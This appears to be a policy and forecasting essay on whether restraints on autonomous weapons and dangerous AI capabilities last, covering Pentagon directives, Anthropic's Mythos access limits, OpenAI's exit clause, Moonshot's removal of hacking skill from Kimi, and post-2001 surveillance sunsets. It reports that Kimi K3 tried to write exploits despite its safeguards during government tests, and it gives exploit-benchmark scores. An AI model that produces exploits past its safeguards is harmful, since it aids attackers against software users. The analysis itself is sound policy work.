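An early sign is useful if it appears more often before a restraint is relaxed than when the restraint holds. Suppose the chance of relaxation is 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. A sign that is twice as likely in cases that end in relaxation doubles the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18 percent. A forecaster should not double the odds again for a second sign that comes from the same decision as the first.

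For American autonomous weapons, several signs had appeared by December 2026:

- Changes in wording. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that a Pentagon AI memo in January had apparently removed a requirement for human judgment over autonomous weapons. This is a weak sign, because the requirement was still in Directive 3000.09.
- Less money for testing. The Pentagon's budget request would cut its operational testing office by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.
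- Staff and authority. The memo that Vincent obtained told officials to give the armed services directions on robotics careers by 4 December, and to consult Congress on new buying powers by the end of the month.
- Faster approval. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes a November memo meant to speed up buying and fielding weapons that destroy drones. Defences against drones are easier to justify than weapons that hunt people, so this says little about the rest.
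- A gap between rules and practice. Congress's auditors found that Pentagon AI projects, including some for recognising targets, do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

Most of these signs come from one department whose secretary wants more drones quickly, so together they are much weaker evidence than five independent signs would be. They are also better evidence about fielding than about permission.

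The Senate Armed Services Committee, by contrast, proposed restrictions in June. Its draft of the annual defence bill would write the directive's review process into law and require a way for operators to stop a weapon. It would also ban the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch, although the ban would not cover choosing nuclear targets. But the same draft urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, so its supporters were not trying to keep such weapons out of service.

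When a country relaxes one restraint on AI, that can also be an early sign that it will relax another. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) asked forecasters about armed uncrewed ships because their use by the United States or China might show greater openness to AI in nuclear command. By July 2026, Just Security had described an American project to develop autonomous armed jet skis.

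For Mythos, Hari suggests watching for a paid plan with the Mythos name, wider access through the verification programme, and any change to Anthropic's statement that access "remains limited". Access widened in October, but only for vetted users. A plan that anyone can buy would be a much stronger sign of deployment if it came without the hacking filters.

### Two questions for 2027

The probabilities below are judgements, and the reasoning is there so that others can change the parts they disagree with.

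> By 31 December 2027, will the Pentagon publish a new version of Directive 3000.09 that exempts more weapons from senior review or removes one of the two rounds of approval?

The text must appear on the U.S. Department of Defense's public directives website, so a leaked memo would not count. A broader definition would count only if the department or the Congressional Research Service confirms that it exempts weapons that previously needed review.

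The chance that a new directive is published by then is perhaps 65 percent. The president has ordered a review and the Autonomous Warfare Command is due to start work in October 2027, but the Pentagon had published nothing three months after its deadline. Whether a new directive loosens the review depends on Congress. Suppose there is a 35 percent chance that the existing review becomes law, and that a new directive would loosen it 20 percent of the time with that law and 60 percent without it. The weighted average is 46 percent, so the chance of a published directive that loosens the review is 0.65 × 0.46, or about 30 percent. This assumes that publication is equally likely with or without the law, though a new law might force a rewrite.

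> By 31 December 2027, will Anthropic let ordinary customers use a Mythos-class model to write working exploits, without applying for approval?

The answer depends on Anthropic's published access rules. Giving a name and a payment card would not count as applying for approval, but an identity check specifically for hacking work would. The model's name does not matter, which avoids the problem with model names on Kalshi.

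This restraint has already lasted eight months, so the later hazard rate from the twelve cases applies. It gives about an 8 percent chance that the restraint will end in the 13 months from early December 2026. A competitor's release could change that estimate, since Anthropic expected other companies to have comparable models by about April 2027, possibly without safeguards. If there is a 60 percent chance that one of them makes such a model public without filters, and the chance that Anthropic drops its approval requirement is 20 percent after such a release and 4 percent otherwise, the overall chance is about 14 percent. The midpoint between the two estimates is 11 percent.

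A major cyberattack could raise or lower this estimate. It might persuade Anthropic that every defender needs the model, but in June 2026 the government responded to a much smaller scare by closing access within three days. Anthropic can also help more defenders without opening the model to attackers, by approving applications faster. For both reasons, a forecaster should probably lower the estimate slightly after an attack, unless the attackers used a model that anyone could already download.

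## What would make voluntary AI limits last?

A voluntary AI limit would probably last longer if the company could suspend it for a fixed period in an emergency, and then had to persuade an independent reviewer, in public, to extend the suspension. The remedies available in late 2026 did only part of this. OpenAI had written down when it may relax its safeguards, but not when it must restore them. Laws and treaties would prevent one organisation from making the decision alone, but neither the US Congress nor the governments negotiating in Geneva had finished theirs. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, used training to remove some of a model's hacking skill, but most of it remained.

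### OpenAI's written exit

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe to release. It covers a model's ability to make biological or chemical weapons, hack, and speed up AI research. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and to stop developing a Critical one until the company has worked out what safeguards would be enough.

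The exit applies if another developer releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards. Once OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this, it may loosen its own requirements in that area if it first judges that doing so will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

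The reasoning behind the clause is that a filter prevents less harm once attackers can get the same help elsewhere, but still gets in the way of legitimate users. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the shorter version OpenAI had announced, "we may adjust our requirements." The full conditions are stricter, but if OpenAI measures each relaxation against a world where a rival's unprotected model is already available, the added risk will usually look small. Several companies reasoning this way could together add a lot of risk. And if OpenAI only has to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, the least careful developer determines how far OpenAI may relax them.

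OpenAI also applies the conditions itself. A group of its leaders makes a recommendation, top management decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The group may ask outside experts for advice but doesn't have to.

Earlier promises show why outside checking matters. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on commitments they had made in 2023 and 2024. The average score was 54 percent overall but only 17 percent for protecting model weights from theft, where 11 companies scored zero. The researchers counted only what companies had published by the end of 2024, so a company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it could also score zero, and outsiders could not tell the difference. They therefore recommend that companies make precise commitments and publish evidence of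 keeping them, for example in a report six months later.

### Does an exit make a limit weaker?

A company can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it likes, so it can abandon even a flat promise without meeting any conditions. A limit that states when it can be lifted is weaker on paper, but it gives the company conditions to meet. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. Under a clause like OpenAI's, it would have had to point to a particular rival's conduct and keep stricter rules than that rival. The pledge might have ended just as soon, but the public would have had a specific claim to check.

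An exit clause also has to cover the pressures a company actually faces. Anthropic's policy already had an exit clause for reckless competitors when the company abandoned its promise to pause, but that clause did not cover unclear evidence of danger or safeguards the company might be unable to build alone.

The 1925 ban on poison gas also had an exception, which probably strengthened it. Countries could reserve the right to retaliate, which threatened anyone who used gas first. OpenAI's clause poses no such threat, because a rival that releases a dangerous model isn't harmed when OpenAI relaxes its own safeguards. The clause is more honest than an unconditional promise, but there is little reason to expect it to make OpenAI's safeguards last longer.

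### What would the Senate's text change?

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules for autonomous weapons that go further than the Pentagon's existing policy, Directive 3000.09, which requires human judgment but does not clearly define it. According to the Arms Control Association, the rules would require that people be able to supervise the weapons and take manual control, that controllers receive enough data to monitor the weapons, and that the weapons record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses.

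A drone that flies without any contact with its crew, like the ten in the claimed Ukrainian test, could hardly meet the supervision requirement. The records would also help investigators, who in Zaporizhzhia had to work out from wreckage whether a drone had chosen its own target.

The law would matter most for the directive rewrite that President Trump ordered on 5 June. A deputy secretary can replace the directive by signing a new one. If Congress wrote the review process into law, the Pentagon could no longer remove it alone, even in a war. The law would also strengthen OpenAI's military contract, whose clause on autonomous weapons depends on government rules. It would do less for Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance, because it is less specific about domestic surveillance than several rival Democratic proposals.

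None of this was law in early December 2026. The House of Representatives had passed its own version of the annual defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*), and the two chambers still had to agree on a single text. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urges legislators to keep robust protections in the bill. The Senate rules have a reasonable chance of becoming law because the committee's Republican majority included them in its draft, even though they came largely from a Democratic bill. The draft's general support for autonomous weapons probably made the rules easier to accept.

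### The Geneva decision

Governments are further from agreement. On 21 November 2026, the countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons, told a group of government experts to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. They put off deciding whether it would be binding.

The convention has 128 members and makes decisions by consensus, so a few members can block the rest. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward"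 after more than ten years of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that governments had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately.

This decision restrains nobody yet, and the experts are due to work until the end of 2028. Russia, which can block the final text, had reportedly begun using autonomous drones in large numbers more than four months before the conference. Even a binding agreement would apply only to countries that joined it.

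An agreed definition could still be useful without a treaty. Ukraine's ban is hard to identify partly because its law does not define an autonomous weapon, and AI companies that refuse military work need to say exactly what they are refusing. A modest rule can also become more important later, as the 1899 ban on gas shells did.

### Training a skill out of a model

Moonshot built its limit into the model. On 23 October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Anyone with enough computers could then run the model without Moonshot's supervision, and filters on Moonshot's servers would not apply. British and American government institutes had tested the previous version, Kimi K3, for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits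 or carry out attacks during those tests.

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the new model's hacking skill to two stages of its training. One used general data that happened to include security material. The other was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, and some of those tasks involved security. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary programming.

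Moonshot then measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the core of Linux. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, the released version solved 81 percent, and K3 had solved 33.3 percent, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

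The new training would have raised the score by about 57 points, and removing the security material cancelled only a sixth of that gain. The model failed twice as often, on 19 percent of the tasks instead of 9.5 percent, which might matter to an attacker who needs every step of a long operation to work. But most of the skill remained, probably because finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same understanding of code as finding one to fix.

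Moonshot wanted to avoid making freely available models more dangerous than they already were. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test. The full version of K3.1 Pro would have set a record for the two companies' open models, but the released version did not. The removal therefore kept Moonshot from adding to the capability attackers could already get by downloading DeepSeek's model, but did not reduce it.

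Restoring a missing skill takes longer than changing a rule. The US military could suspend the GPS error with a command to its satellites, and Anthropic can open Mythos to another customer by changing a permission. Restoring the skill to Kimi requires suitable training material, many expensive chips and people who know how to retrain a very large model. That could take weeks, even if the company's leaders approve it in an afternoon.

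But Moonshot had already trained a version with the extra skill to make the comparison. Unless it deleted that version, Moonshot could release it as quickly as Anthropic could change a permission. Once a model's weights are public, other people can also retrain it. A technical limit therefore lasts only if nobody keeps the unrestricted version.

Removing a skill also affects defenders and attackers equally. Anthropic's tiers give a vetted hospital more access than an anonymous user, but a hospital that downloads Kimi gets the same 81 percent as a criminal.

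### Higgs's ratchet

An emergency exception to an AI limit is safer if the limit comes back afterwards. The best-known reason to doubt that it will comes from *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), in which the economic historian Robert Higgs studied the growth of the American government through two world wars and the Depression. The government's powers expanded sharply in each emergency and shrank afterwards, but remained greater than they would have been without the emergency. Higgs compared this to a ratchet, a wheel that turns freely one way and catches when it turns back.

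Several things keep emergency measures in place after a crisis ends. New agencies have staff who want to keep their jobs, and people who benefit from a programme defend it. Court rulings that allowed one emergency power become precedents for the next. Higgs gave most weight to changes in belief, since people who have lived with a power for years may stop finding it strange. For example, employers began withholding federal income tax from most Americans' wages in 1943 to help pay for the war, and they still do.

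The cases of held-back capabilities are mixed. The GPS error returned within months of the Gulf War, but the emergency route for COVID-19 tests lasted for years. American surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is a better test, because Congress knew that emergency powers could outlast the emergency and gave many of the new ones an expiry date.

### Surveillance after 11 September 2001

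A 1978 law generally required the government to get an order from a secret court before wiretapping people in the United States for intelligence purposes. On 4 October 2001, 23 days after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect some international calls and emails without such an order. The programme also collected phone and internet records in bulk. The phone records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The law, which carried criminal penalties, delayed the programme by about three weeks at most.

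Congress acted openly, passing the Patriot Act, which Bush signed on 26 October. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions had a sunset clause, an expiry date set for the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006 and gave the other two a new expiry date, which it kept postponing.

One of those two let investigators demand business records relevant to a terrorism case. Congress renewed it in March 2006, and two months later the secret court accepted the government's argument that practically every American's phone records were relevant. The NSA had already been collecting those records for more than four years on the president's authority. From then on, the court had to reapprove the collection about every 90 days, and it did so until 2015.

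In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists one of the court's orders. In January 2014 an independent federal board reported that it had found no case in which the phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. On 7 May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the Patriot Act had never authorised the collection. The provision expired on 1 June, and the next day Congress restored it without the power to collect in bulk. The NSA stopped bulk collection on 29 November 2015, more than 14 years after it started.

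Higgs's argument fits most of this record. The powers shrank, but 14 of the original 16 provisions are permanent, and public exposure did much more to shrink the powers than the end of any emergency did. But the two provisions that kept their sunset clauses lapsed again in March 2020, when Congress and the president could not agree on a renewal, so powers gained in a crisis can later shrink a lot. It is also hard to say how much surveillance there would have been without the attacks, since phones and computers were producing more data every year.

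### Why did the expiry dates fail for so long?

The length of the term made little difference. Bush's secret orders lasted only 30 to 60 days each, but he and a few officials decided whether to renew them, and they kept the programme going for more than five years. The one serious interruption came in March 2004, when leaders of the Justice Department refused to certify that the whole programme was lawful and prepared to resign. Bush halted the bulk collection of internet records, but the secret court let it resume four months later.

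The court orders for phone records failed to limit the collection, even though they lasted only 90 days and had an outside reviewer. The judges heard only from the government, and the people who might have objected did not know about the collection. Members of Congress could read a classified account before the votes of 2010 and 2011, but they could not tell voters what was in it.

The expiry date stayed the same after June 2013, but the public now knew about the collection, the independent board had examined its results, and the phone companies could keep the records and hand over particular ones when a court approved. The approaching expiry date then helped the critics, because supporters needed a majority to keep the programme. Without an expiry date, the critics would have needed a majority, and probably the president's signature, to end it.

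The European Union's 2020 licensing of mask exports was easier to let expire, because few people had come to rely on it and exporters wanted it gone. The first rule lasted six weeks. The Commission replaced it with a 30-day rule, which lapsed once supplies had improved.

### The case for limits that bend

A limit that allows no exceptions may lead to deaths. In February 2020, American laboratories that had working COVID-19 tests could not use them while the virus spread. Similarly, a hospital under cyberattack may need the best available model within hours, but a company that never grants exceptions would refuse access.

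Rigid limits can also push officials towards secrecy. The Bush administration went around the 1978 law, later arguing that asking Congress to amend it would have been difficult and might have exposed the programme. A quick, public way to get temporary powers under the law would have weakened that excuse. The argument against such a provision is that frightened people tend to overestimate how much a forbidden tool will help. The phone records that seemed vital in 2001 turned out to be nearly useless. This is a good reason to demand more evidence for extending an exception than for granting its first few weeks.

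The main designs differ in what happens if nobody makes a decision:

| Exception | Who can extend or end it | If nobody acts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret surveillance orders, 2001 | The president | It expires after 30 to 60 days | More than five years of renewals |
| Court orders for phone records, 2006 | A secret court that hears only the government | It expires after about 90 days | Nine years of renewals |
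| Patriot Act provisions with sunsets, 2001 | Congress | They expire on a set date | 14 of 16 made permanent |
| EU mask licences, 2020 | European Commission | They expire after a few weeks | Ended after about ten weeks |
| Emergency declaration for COVID-19 tests, 2020 | US health secretary | It continues | Almost seven years |
| OpenAI's exit clause, 2025 | OpenAI | Lower safeguards continue | Not yet known |

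A better design for an AI company might allow a 60-day exception to its limits after a defined event, such as an attack that shuts down several hospitals. The company would announce the exception immediately and run the model on its own computers, so that a reviewer could inspect records of its use. Access would end after 60 days unless the reviewer heard from both the company and critics and then approved another 60 days.

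Choosing the reviewer is the hard part. A panel paid by the company may be reluctant to refuse it. A government may want the capability for itself, as the Pentagon did when it demanded that Anthropic drop its limits. It may also shut everyone out, as the Commerce Department's order did in June 2026. A panel that includes technical experts, users and critics would be more independent, but it would need enough staff to decide before the deadline, or people could lose a working tool because of the delay.

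This design would suit the limit on access to Mythos better than the limit on fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive objected to such weapons mainly because today's models are too unreliable, and a 60-day exception would not make them more reliable. The design would not work at all for a model like Kimi, because a company cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded.
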